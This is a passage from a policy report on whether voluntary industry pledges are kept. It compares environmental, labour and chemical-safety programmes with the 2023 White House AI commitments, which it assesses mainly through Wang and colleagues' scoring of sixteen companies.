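This history does not show whether the companies kept the code. In January 2000, Greenhouse reported in *Anti-Sweatshop Movement Is Achieving Gains Overseas* that some factories supplying brands such as Nike and the Gap had reduced child labour, used less dangerous chemicals and required fewer employees to work 80-hour weeks. But labour groups credited pressure from students and other campaigners, and the Fair Labor Association was still very new, so the improvements are weak evidence that the agreement worked.

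### Coverage, region, size and voice

Signatories are representative if they resemble the companies that cause the problem. Part of this is coverage, which depends on whether one counts companies, emissions or output. The 33/50 programme, for example, covered a small share of the eligible companies but most of the pollution it targeted. For problems like factory pollution, the share of emissions is usually the better measure. The share of output can mislead if the main danger is a rare disaster, because one small company outside the pledge could cause it.

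The companies' size and location also matter. Large companies are often more willing to sign because they attract more attention and can spread the cost over more sales. If small firms face higher costs per unit, the large firms' success is weak evidence that small firms could keep the same promise. A pledge may also cover most of the market in one country and very little elsewhere. The carmakers' declaration at Glasgow had signatories from several continents, but the world's two largest carmakers did not sign it. Some large AI developers also stayed out of the White House accord of 2026.

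A pledge can have high coverage without giving a say to the people it should protect. The clothing agreement mostly concerned workers in Asia and Latin America, but the two unions in the partnership represented workers in North America. They may have cared about conditions for foreign workers while also wanting to protect jobs at home, since higher standards abroad would make imported clothes more expensive. A union from Indonesia or Honduras might have had different priorities.

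Workers can also help to check a pledge because they see what happens when inspectors are away. David Schilling, who represented the Interfaith Center in the partnership, argued that workers would be less willing to confide in monitors they associated with the company, and wanted local community groups to have a larger role. The Bangladesh Accord, a later agreement on factory safety, gave unions seats on its governing body. Such arrangements plausibly lead to better promises and more honest reporting, but the clothing partnership provides no evidence of this because the unions left before monitoring began.

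### Early and late joiners in Climate Challenge

In 1993 President Clinton announced that the United States would return its greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. His administration was considering limiting emissions and letting companies trade credits. This worried power companies, whose fossil fuel plants produced about 40% of the country's carbon dioxide. Their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, worked with the Department of Energy to create a voluntary alternative called Climate Challenge. The department said that an effective voluntary effort might make legislation unnecessary.

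Industry bodies signed a general agreement in April 1994, and companies then negotiated their own commitments for 2000. Companies had to report their progress every year, but the programme set no limits on emissions, and they could leave without penalty. By the end, the department had signed 124 agreements with companies that accounted for about 60% of the industry's 1990 carbon emissions.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 132 large investor-owned utilities. Of these, 62 joined early, after more than a year of negotiations over the programme's rules, and signed at a March 1995 ceremony attended by officials including Vice President Al Gore. Another 21 joined between late 1995 and 1998, after the programme had been designed, and 49 never joined.

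The researchers first estimated how likely each company was to join early, join late or stay out, based on its size, finances and political surroundings. They then tested whether these likelihoods predicted each company's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000, allowing for other influences such as the fuels it used, the age of its plants and any mergers.

Early joiners reduced their emissions significantly more than companies that never joined, but late joiners did not. Participants as a whole did not differ significantly from non-participants either, so the programme had no detectable effect overall, even though it covered much of the industry.

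The size of the early joiners' reduction is unclear. Delmas and Montes-Sancho put it at 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for all participants. But in their worked example, an early joiner's emissions fall from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, a drop of about 70%, which would be extraordinary for a power company in four years. The direction of the result is more reliable than either number.

Late joiners may have had little reason to do more than sign. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that participants had already promised to reduce, avoid or store the equivalent of more than 44 million metric tons of carbon. A company that joined afterwards could expect the programme to look successful whatever the company did. But staying out could be embarrassing. One non-profit listed the utility Virginia Power among the country's worst polluters partly because it had not joined. Signing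 was an easy way to avoid such criticism, because outsiders paid more attention to who had joined than to what members did.

The evidence is weaker for late joiners than for early ones. The sample included only 21 late joiners, so the study could easily have missed a modest reduction. Some signed in 1997 or 1998, so they had less time to change their plants before the data ended in 2000.

### Broad membership or a deep promise?

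If every signatory must accept the same text, the least willing firm can limit how much the pledge requires. Suppose ten firms of equal size would accept extra pollution cuts of at most 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 units. A firm signs only if the pledge requires no more than its limit, and every firm that signs keeps the pledge.

| Cut required of each signatory | Firms that sign | Total extra cut |
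|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 10 | 20 units |
| 6 units | 8 | 48 units |
| 10 units | 6 | 60 units |
| 14 units | 4 | 56 units |
| 20 units | 1 | 20 units |

A pledge that every firm signs achieves no more than a very demanding pledge that only one firm signs. The best result in the table comes from a pledge that four of the ten firms refuse to sign.

The clothing partnership faced this trade-off. According to an article in the Marxists Internet Archive that sympathised with the unions, companies wanted standards loose enough that other companies would join, while the unions and several human rights groups wanted stricter ones. The companies' position was partly self-interested, but a strict code covering only ten brands would have left most clothing workers unprotected.

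A narrow pledge can also leave most of the problem unaddressed. The firms in the example are the same size, but in practice the least willing firm might produce half of the industry's pollution. A strict pledge that this firm refused to sign could then achieve less than a weaker one that it would sign. If keeping the pledge is expensive, customers may switch to cheaper products from firms that have not signed, and those firms' extra pollution will offset part of the signatories' cuts.

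Letting each firm write its own promise avoids the need for a common level. If all ten firms in the example promised as much as they would accept, the total cut would be 110 units. But each would have an incentive to claim it could do less, and outsiders would struggle to tell caution from bluffing. The White House climate pledge of 2015 used individual promises, and some went much further than others. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest a compromise that sorts members into tiers by performance. A company could then join at a low level without getting the same credit as one that had done much more.

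### Companies that differed before they signed

The early joiners in Climate Challenge had more reason to cut emissions than the other utilities. They operated in states whose members of Congress were more likely to vote for environmental laws, and they spent more on dealing with regulators. They were also more likely to be among the largest electricity sellers in a state, and had invested more in controlling air pollution. The late joiners had invested less in controlling air pollution than the companies that never joined.

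The researchers tried to adjust for such differences, but they had no data on how the companies were managed. Managers who cared about emissions might have joined early, and might have made the same cuts without the programme. The Department of Energy had also suggested that companies might later get credit for early reductions, so companies already planning cuts had a reason to sign quickly and put those cuts on record.

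Even with a perfect adjustment, the study could not separate the effect of helping to write the rules from the effect of joining early, because the early joiners did both. They might have cut emissions because they felt bound by rules they had helped to write, or because signing at a public ceremony brought them more scrutiny. The same caution applies to AI, where companies that signed the White House pledges first have scored higher than those that joined later.

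Companies may also want to help write a pledge for opposite reasons. Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite research suggesting that chemical companies which had already invested in safety helped start an industry programme partly to impose costs on their competitors. Such companies would favour a demanding pledge that they could easily keep. A company with a poor record might take part to keep the pledge weak. Both kinds of company could comply well, but only the first would have made the pledge more demanding for others.

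A fair test would choose at random which companies help write a pledge. A government could, for example, draw lots for places on a drafting committee and then ask all the applicants to sign the same text. If the companies that won places later cut pollution more than the others, helping to write the pledge would be a likely reason. No one appears to have tried this with a summit pledge.

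## Which monitoring and enforcement arrangements work?

The arrangements with the best record combine an independent check on the promised result with a penalty for companies that fail it. Under the Amazon Soy Moratorium, traders refused to buy from farms that satellite images showed were growing soy on newly cleared forest. In Bangladesh, clothing brands signed a contract that let unions take them to arbitration. Where companies only reported on themselves, those that joined a program often did no better than those that didn't. Outside audits alone may not be enough. The American chemical industry began requiring outside certification in 2005, and researchers found no clear effect on pollution or accidents.

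Most of these programmes did not begin at summits, but they are useful here because they differ clearly in who checks companies and what happens to those that fail, details that many summit pledges do not specify.

| Programme | Who checks | Who learns the result | What a breach costs | What researchers or the scheme found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Compact | The company | Readers of its report | Removal, for not reporting | More policies, but a worse record on costly problems |
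| Responsible Care before 2005 | The company, with peer reviews from 1996 | Mainly the trade association | Expulsion in theory | Slower pollution cuts than non-members, fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside certifiers | The company and the association | Loss of certification | No clear further effect |
| Amazon Soy Moratorium | Satellite analysts and auditors | Traders, campaigners and the public | Farmers lose buyers | 35% less clearing in areas at risk |
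| Bangladesh Accord | Independent engineers | The public | Factories lose buyers, brands face arbitration | About 85% of hazards repaired in five years |
| US deception law | A federal agency | The public, once there is a case | A binding order, then fines for breaking it | No overall compliance rate |

### The UN Global Compact

UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan announced the Global Compact at the World Economic Forum in 1999, and it began the following year. A company joins when its chief executive signs a letter supporting the Compact's principles (now ten) on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. It must report on its progress every year. Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, note that the Compact does not verify these reports. At first, a new member could go four years without filing a report before the Compact removed it. The Compact later cut this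 limit to two years.

The founders chose this design because they saw the Compact as a place where companies would learn from each other. They kept the entry requirements low so that companies with serious problems could join and improve. Georg Kell, its executive director, said that it "does not make judgments". UN inspectors later criticised the lack of effective monitoring, and the Compact replied that it had excluded more than 2,000 companies, according to Common Dreams (2011). But the Compact removes companies for failing to report, so a company with a poor record can stay if it submits its reports.

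Berliner and Prakash tested whether joining the Compact changed what companies did. They followed 2,950 large American firms from 2000 to 2010, 42 of which joined. A ratings company scored each firm every year on "strengths" and "concerns". Strengths were mostly policies and programmes, such as a recycling scheme or a human rights policy. Concerns were problems that cost more to fix, such as hazardous waste, heavy emissions or labour abuses by suppliers. The researchers measured how each member's scores changed after it joined, and subtracted the change in other firms' scores over the same years.

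Members gained about 1.1 strengths relative to other firms, but also about 0.5 concerns. The rise in concerns was smaller, but still present, when the researchers compared members only with firms of similar size and profits. They conclude that members took cheap, visible steps and avoided expensive ones.

The rise in concerns may have other explanations. Companies that joined already had more concerns than others, and some may have joined because they expected more criticism. Membership might also attract scrutiny, although the researchers found no sign that raters looked harder for members' problems. The sample included only 42 members, so the study is better evidence that joining did not improve costly conduct than that joining made it worse.

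### Responsible Care before outside audits

The main American chemical trade association created Responsible Care in the late 1980s. Public trust in the industry had fallen, partly because a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

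King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* points out that the codes told companies what to do but set no level of performance. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could choose by how much and could start with office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the results to the association. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but had expelled none by the time of the study.

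King and Lenox followed about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using the same public database of toxic releases as the 33/50 studies. Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, they divided the pounds released of each chemical by the smallest spill that requires emergency action. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same industry.

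Firms that joined the programme polluted more than their peers and then improved more slowly than non-members. The second finding is less certain, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own past. This stricter method relies on the few firms that joined or left during the study. Members did not improve faster than non-members in either analysis.

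The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by almost half over the decade. Non-members cut emissions faster after 1990 than before, while members' pace hardly changed. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the firms that had not joined. If so, it helped to reduce pollution, but mostly among those firms.

Later research estimated that from 1988 to 2001 members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than they would have without the programme. It also found fewer accidents, with a reduction of about three a year for every 100 plants by one method and fewer than one by another. A programme with so little enforcement may have done better on accidents because they injure a company's own staff and destroy its equipment, whereas people outside the company bear much of the harm from routine pollution.

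### What outside certification changed

Members did not always keep even simple promises. The programme required them to make their safety and environmental policies public, so in 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, called 192 plants with nine questions about those policies. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58% responded and that 17% of those, or about one in ten of the plants called, answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by other chemical companies, but these did not look for breaches of regulations. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants could and would provide the required information.

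The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, approved compulsory outside certification in 2002. The requirement took effect in 2005. Every member had to complete a first round by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

This change allowed researchers to compare members with other chemical firms before and after the new checks. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents.

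An earlier emissions result was more encouraging. Berliner and Prakash cite a 2013 working paper by the same researchers as evidence that members began to pollute less than non-members once monitoring started. The 2019 article, which supersedes the working paper, does not support that claim, so the earlier paper is no longer good evidence that auditing works.

The most likely explanation is that the certifiers assessed whether a company had the required management system, while the codes left the level of emissions to the company. A plant could therefore have good procedures and emit as much as before. Li and colleagues also suggest that regulation had caught up with the programme's requirements, and that non-members may have caught up on safety. The studies could also have missed a modest effect, especially if certification helped only some plants.

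The American Chemistry Council's own figures cannot show whether outside audits reduce emissions, because they do not cover comparable non-members. *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 plants undergo these audits and that members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017. Members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2%, while the number of plants reporting them grew by 14%.

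Other certified programmes have mixed results. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, also requires outside audits. Berliner and Prakash cite research that found that certified American plants complied better with air pollution law, and a British study that found no improvement in regulatory performance.

In nuclear power, a government regulator backed up the industry's own inspectors. American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Twice, the institute gave its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite research crediting the institute with reducing the risk of accidents. But nuclear power had few companies and little price competition, so members had less to gain from cutting corners than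 chemical manufacturers did.

### Refusing to buy: the Amazon Soy Moratorium

In 2006 Greenpeace linked soy farming to the destruction of the Amazon, and the main traders, including Cargill, Bunge and ADM, agreed to stop buying soy from newly cleared land there. The final terms applied to land cleared after July 2008. Analysts used satellite images to find soy growing on land cleared after that date, and auditors checked the traders' purchases. A working group of companies and campaigners published the results.

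Farmers had a strong reason to comply because the signatory traders bought much of the region's crop. The traders did not have to compete for the cheapest soy, since their main rivals had accepted the same rule. A farmer could lose buyers after one satellite image showed a violation, without a court getting involved.

The moratorium reduced clearing in at-risk areas by 35% in its first decade without hurting productivity, according to a study in *Science* summarised in AP's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026). In Swissinfo's *Sustainable soy*, Greenpeace says the share of new soy growing on cleared forest fell from 30% before the agreement to 4% by July 2025, while Brazil's soy production tripled. The 35% is the better guide to what the moratorium added, because the study estimated the moratorium's effect. Greenpeace's before-and-after comparison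 may partly reflect Brazil's own policing of the forest, which was also strengthened in the moratorium's early years.

Some of the clearing may have moved elsewhere. A farmer could plant soy on old pasture, and the displaced rancher could then clear forest for cattle. The moratorium did not cover the Cerrado, the savanna next to the Amazon, where soy farming has replaced much of the natural vegetation. A farmer could also sell soy from an old field while clearing another part of the same farm for a different use. Researchers and campaigners disagree about how much clearing was displaced in these ways, and an estimate for at-risk areas inside the Amazon is not enough to settle the question.

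Farmers objected mainly that the moratorium was stricter than the law. Brazil allows landowners in the Amazon to clear 20% of their land, but the traders refused soy from any newly cleared field, even if the clearing was legal. The farmers' allies attacked the scheme, and in August 2025 Brazil's competition authority ordered the working group to stop its audits, stop publishing reports and remove its documents from the internet. The authority argued that competing companies had jointly set the conditions for buying soy. The Supreme Court suspended the order while it considered the case.

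Attacking the moratorium through taxes was more effective. Major soy-producing states passed laws withdrawing tax benefits from companies that took part, and the big traders left in January 2026. In August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled the voluntary pact constitutional but also upheld the state laws. AP notes that the traders' association, ABIOVE, referred to the moratorium in the past tense after the ruling. The study in *Science* estimated that ending the moratorium could lead to 1.4 million hectares of additional clearing over ten years.

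The moratorium penalized farmers who broke its terms but had no comparable penalty for traders who left. For almost two decades this mattered little, because foreign customers and campaigners wanted the traders to stay. Once the state laws raised the cost of membership (C in the condition for keeping a pledge), the agreement had no way to stop traders from leaving.

### A binding contract in Bangladesh

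In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them clothing workers. Auditors had already visited factories in the building. As with the chemical certificates, a factory could pass without being checked for the main danger, because the audits covered working conditions and not the building's structure.

Within weeks, clothing brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 companies eventually joined, including H&M and Inditex, the owner of Zara. Signing was voluntary, but the Accord was legally binding on companies that signed. Companies and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization.

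Independent engineers inspected the factories for fire, electrical and structural hazards. The Accord published each inspection report and repair plan, so workers, campaigners and rival brands could see which factories were late. Brands had to help make repairs affordable and to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them.

Unions could also bring a complaint against a brand. If the steering committee could not resolve it, either side could go to arbitration, and national courts could enforce the award. In 2016, two global union federations used this procedure against two brands, accusing them of failing to make suppliers complete repairs on time. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs. The settlements show that the procedure could make a brand pay, but not how the arbitrators would have ruled.

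Walmart, Gap, Target and other mostly North American companies formed a separate scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It too inspected factories, published the results and stopped doing business with factories that would not make repairs. But the companies ran it without unions on the board, and unions could not take them to arbitration.

The Accord reported that factories had repaired about 85% of the hazards found in initial inspections by May 2018, when its first five-year term ended. That rate had risen to about 90% by around the end of the year. The company-run Alliance reported 93% when it closed that December, so its reported rate was only about three percentage points higher at a similar date.

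The rates also depend on which factories each scheme counted. Suppose ten factories each have 100 hazards. Nine of them repair 95 and the tenth repairs 20, so the overall rate is 87.5%. If the scheme expels the tenth factory and stops counting it, the rate rises to 95% without any further repairs. Both schemes cut ties with factories that made too little progress. The Alliance covered roughly 700 factories, compared with at least 1,600 for the Accord.

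Many factories supplied members of both schemes, so the same repair could count towards both rates. In a single percentage, a missing exit sign also counts as much as a weak column, even though the structural and fire protection work left at the end was often the most expensive. The Alliance might also have achieved less without a stricter rival that campaigners could hold up as an example.

The two schemes show that published inspections and the threat of losing buyers can lead to extensive physical improvements under either kind of management, but they do not prove that union seats or arbitration led to more repairs. The difference in legal force matters more if a brand loses interest. The Accord's unions could pursue a brand that stopped doing its part, while workers in Alliance factories had to rely on the companies' continued commitment.

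### When a broken promise becomes deception

A pledge can have legal consequences even without a contract. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use this ban against a company that tells the public one thing and does another.

Under the policy it adopted in 1983, the FTC has to show that a company made a claim, omitted something or acted in a way that is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances. It also has to show that the claim, omission or act is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

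The FTC has used this power most often on privacy. No general federal law required most websites to have a privacy policy, but once a company published one, the FTC could treat a breach as deception. In 1998 it brought its first internet privacy case against GeoCities, a web-hosting company, for misrepresenting how it used members' personal information. In 2000 it sued Toysmart, a failed online toy shop that had promised never to share customers' data and then tried to sell it. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, which had loosened its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data it had already collected.

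The closest precedent for a summit pledge is Safe Harbor, a scheme that the United States and the European Union agreed in 2000. American companies could voluntarily certify that they followed a set of privacy principles when they received Europeans' data. The FTC could act against a company that falsely claimed to take part or did not follow the principles, and it brought dozens of cases under Safe Harbor and its successor. Many were against companies that still advertised a certification they had let lapse, which is much easier to prove than a failure to follow the principles.

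Summit pledges are often harder to fit into this framework. A company that pledges only to "work towards" a goal may have promised too little for anyone to show a breach. A missed target does not prove deception, because a company can make an honest promise and later change its plans. The case for deception is stronger if the company never intended to act, or if it stops following the pledge but keeps telling customers that it does. The FTC would also have to show that the pledge mattered to consumers, which may be difficult if the company made it mainly to governments.

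The penalties for a first breach are usually light. The FTC generally obtains an order that forbids further deception and may require outside assessments for up to 20 years. It can seek civil fines if the company breaks the order. Facebook, for example, accepted an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the main method the FTC had used to win refunds for consumers directly in federal court. Consumers cannot sue under Section 5 themselves, and a company can usually avoid future liability by openly withdrawing its promise.

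State law can reach further. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that the statements were part of a political debate and constitutionally protected. California's Supreme Court disagreed in 2002 and let the case continue. Nike settled the next year, so no court decided whether its statements were false. Under the settlement it paid $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which grew out of the White House clothing partnership.

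Deception law may also discourage useful promises, because a company is more exposed to FTC enforcement if it publishes a precise commitment than if it says something vague or nothing at all. Legislators can avoid this by requiring every company to publish its commitments and follow them, as some American states have begun to do for AI developers.

### What the wider reviews found

*Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, a 2003 review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), found that companies had met most of the targets in voluntary environmental programmes, but that few programmes had improved the environment significantly beyond what would have happened anyway. Many of the climate and food pledges have a similar record. The OECD thought voluntary programmes could do better if companies faced a real threat of other measures when they missed their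 targets.

Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer reached a similar view in *Reality Check* (2007), a collection of case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan. Where the studies detected an effect, it was typically only around 5% compared with what would otherwise have happened. Both reviews cover only environmental programmes and predate the Bangladesh Accord and most of the evidence on the soy moratorium, so they offer little evidence on schemes with stronger sanctions.

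In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Lenox, says that successful programmes draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, assess compliance clearly and impartially, and can change their rules as circumstances change. The first two features fit the cases here well. The third might have helped the soy traders negotiate with farmers who objected to losing sales for clearing land legally, although the farmers' political allies probably would not have accepted a compromise.

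Stronger enforcement can also reduce the number of companies that join. Berliner and Prakash warn that strict monitoring is expensive and may deter them. Gap, for example, declined to sign the Bangladesh Accord because it feared lawsuits in American courts, and helped found the Alliance instead.

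## Did AI companies keep their 2023 White House and 2024 Munich pledges?

By the end of 2024, AI companies had published evidence of keeping about half of their 2023 White House pledges, according to the most thorough count. They may have done more without publishing it, and nobody measured what they were already doing before they signed. The evidence on the 2024 Munich pledge, which concerned deceptive AI content in elections, is weaker because it comes from the companies' own accounts, and many gave few details or none.

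### Eight commitments and a scope clause

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI became the first companies to sign the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023). Two of its eight commitments concern safety. Companies promised to do red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company try to make a system behave dangerously, and to work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. Two more concern security. Companies promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it, and to reward outsiders for reporting flaws.

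The other four commitments concern public trust. The companies pledged to develop watermarks or other ways to show that sound and images came from AI, and to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. They also pledged to prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination, and to develop AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

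Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed the commitments that September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action". Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

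Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that a company could release a model as capable as GPT-4 without these commitments applying to it. The wording also left unclear whether the frontier would move as companies released better models. If it did, a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have a model covered by these commitments.

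The White House changed the clause for the September signatories so that it covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one. If a company released a model that was more powerful than its previous best but less powerful than GPT-4, the September wording would cover it but the July wording would not.

### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the pledge, for 480 judgments in all. They used only documents that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside research. For indicators about a particular model, they judged each company on its flagship, such as OpenAI's o1.

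One indicator covers whether a company carries out internal red-teaming. To get the point, a company had to distinguish this work from external testing and show that the red-teaming covered misuse, risks to society and national security. Amazon got the point because it described manual red-teaming by its own staff. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises but got no point, because it did not show that they covered the three areas.

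Two of the researchers scored every pair separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 (76%). The whole team settled the rest. Two people who awarded points at random to about half the pairs would agree on about half of them, so 76% is less impressive than it sounds. Wang and colleagues blame many of the disagreements on the vague wording of the commitments.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
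|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% (17% in the abstract) |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with 4 points (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

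### Why the average differs between versions

The companies earned 256 of the 480 points, an average of 53.3%, according to the full version of the paper by Wang and colleagues. The figure is 54% in the conference version's abstract, 53.3% in that version's results, and 52% in the abstract on the publisher's website.

Part of the difference may come from Palantir, which sells data analysis software. The abstracts report an average of 17% for protecting model weights, with Palantir among 11 companies at zero. But the detailed results give Palantir all three points by default, because the researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models. This raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. The 17% is the better guide to published evidence, because Palantir received its three points without any. Removing those points, and one point for Scale AI that the paper's notes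 contradict, would make the overall average 52.5%.

Default points had a larger effect on the watermarking scores. Eight of the companies made no audio or image models but got full marks for this commitment. Leaving their 32 points and Palantir's three out of both the points earned and the points available lowers the average to 221 of 445, or 50%, and Palantir's own score from 47% to 30%.

The result also depends on how the points are averaged. The overall score gives each indicator equal weight, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counts more than three times as much as rewarding outside reports, with two. This helps IBM, which got six of the seven points for public reporting but none for red-teaming, protecting model weights or rewarding outside reports. IBM scores 53% when indicators count equally and 44% when commitments do. Weighting the commitments equally lowers the average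 across all companies to 49%. Neither method is clearly right, because the pledge does not rank the commitments by importance.

### Early signatories and Forum members

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the cut-off, so the two-month difference is unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices fit the commitments better.

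Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for advanced AI safety, scored 74% on average, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership helped companies earn credit on two of the information-sharing indicators. Without those two indicators, the gap narrows from 34 percentage points to about 30, so credit for membership explains little of it.

All six Forum members signed in July 2023, so it is hard to separate the effect of signing early from that of membership. Inflection is the only early signatory outside the Forum, and it scored 37%, below the average for the September group. This suggests signing early mattered less than being a leading developer. But Inflection is only one company, and Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024. As in the Climate Challenge programme for American power companies, the early signatories probably differed from the others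 before they signed.

### What a missing point means

Because the score relies on what companies disclose, a company may have missed a point for something it did but didn't publicize. A company could also miss a point if the researchers thought its published evidence was insufficient. For example, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund for AI education. OpenAI got no point for helping citizens understand AI because the fund's description covered the technology's capabilities but not its nature, limitations and impact.

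Only the public reporting commitment clearly required companies to publish this kind of evidence, so failing to publish it under that commitment comes closest to a broken promise. The average of 64% combines very different results. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only five published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard. Only five published the results of adversarial testing, in which testers attack a model to see whether it is fit for release.

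Even these gaps do not prove that companies broke the pledge. It required reports only for significant new models within scope, and safety evaluations only where publishing them was responsible. Under the July wording, companies had not promised to report on a flagship model weaker than GPT-4.

Companies also have good reason to keep some security measures secret, because details of how they protect model weights could help a thief. But a company can disclose that it has a programme to detect insider threats without explaining how it works. Wang and colleagues note that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so others could probably say more without much risk. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence of poor security, but better evidence that a company told the public less than it could have.

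Some commitments did not fit the companies that signed them. The promise to protect model weights covers "proprietary and unreleased" models, but Meta's score is based on Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download. Meta may have had unreleased models to protect, but its score of zero is little evidence that it failed to protect them.

The scoring was lenient in other places. Every company got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the government's US AI Safety Institute, even if it did little there. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The true rate of delivery could therefore be lower than 53%.

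The study has no baseline from before the pledge, so it cannot measure how much the pledge changed what companies did. Salesforce, for example, earned its point for protecting children through its role in a task force described in a 2019 document, four years before it signed. Other measures came later and may have resulted from the pledge. Four signatories founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. But companies and officials had other reasons to take these steps, including growing public concern about AI.

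### Three ways to write a better pledge

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state precisely both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. That precision would have prevented many of the scoring disagreements. "Protecting children", for instance, could mean blocking abusive images or limiting how young children use a chatbot.

They also recommend tailoring commitments to each company or its role in the industry. A company that builds no models would then not promise to protect model weights, and researchers would not have to give it either a zero or a full score that it didn't deserve.

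Their third recommendation is that the public be able to verify what companies do. Companies could, for example, commit to publishing a report six months after signing that lists what they did for each commitment and what they changed because of it, so that failing to publish one would be a breach. The researchers praise Anthropic for a web page that matches its actions to its commitments, but add that such a page does not prove the company met them. Even with such reports, outsiders would have to trust a company's account of what changed unless it had also reported on its conduct before the pledge. Where secrecy is justified, someone would have to check the evidence in private.

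The White House adopted some of this approach in September 2024, when it secured voluntary commitments on image-based sexual abuse. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to source their training data responsibly, test their models for abusive output and remove nude images from training data when appropriate. Common Crawl, a non-profit that supplies web data but does not build AI models, promised only to source its data responsibly. Wang and colleagues add that Meta and Microsoft took on different obligations because they run different platforms. No comparable study appears to have scored these commitments.

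### Other checks on the White House pledge

Earlier reviews reached similar conclusions with less evidence. A year after the White House pledges, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, it found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on information sharing, public reporting and flaw reporting by outsiders. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, also published a year after the pledges, called adherence "patchy".

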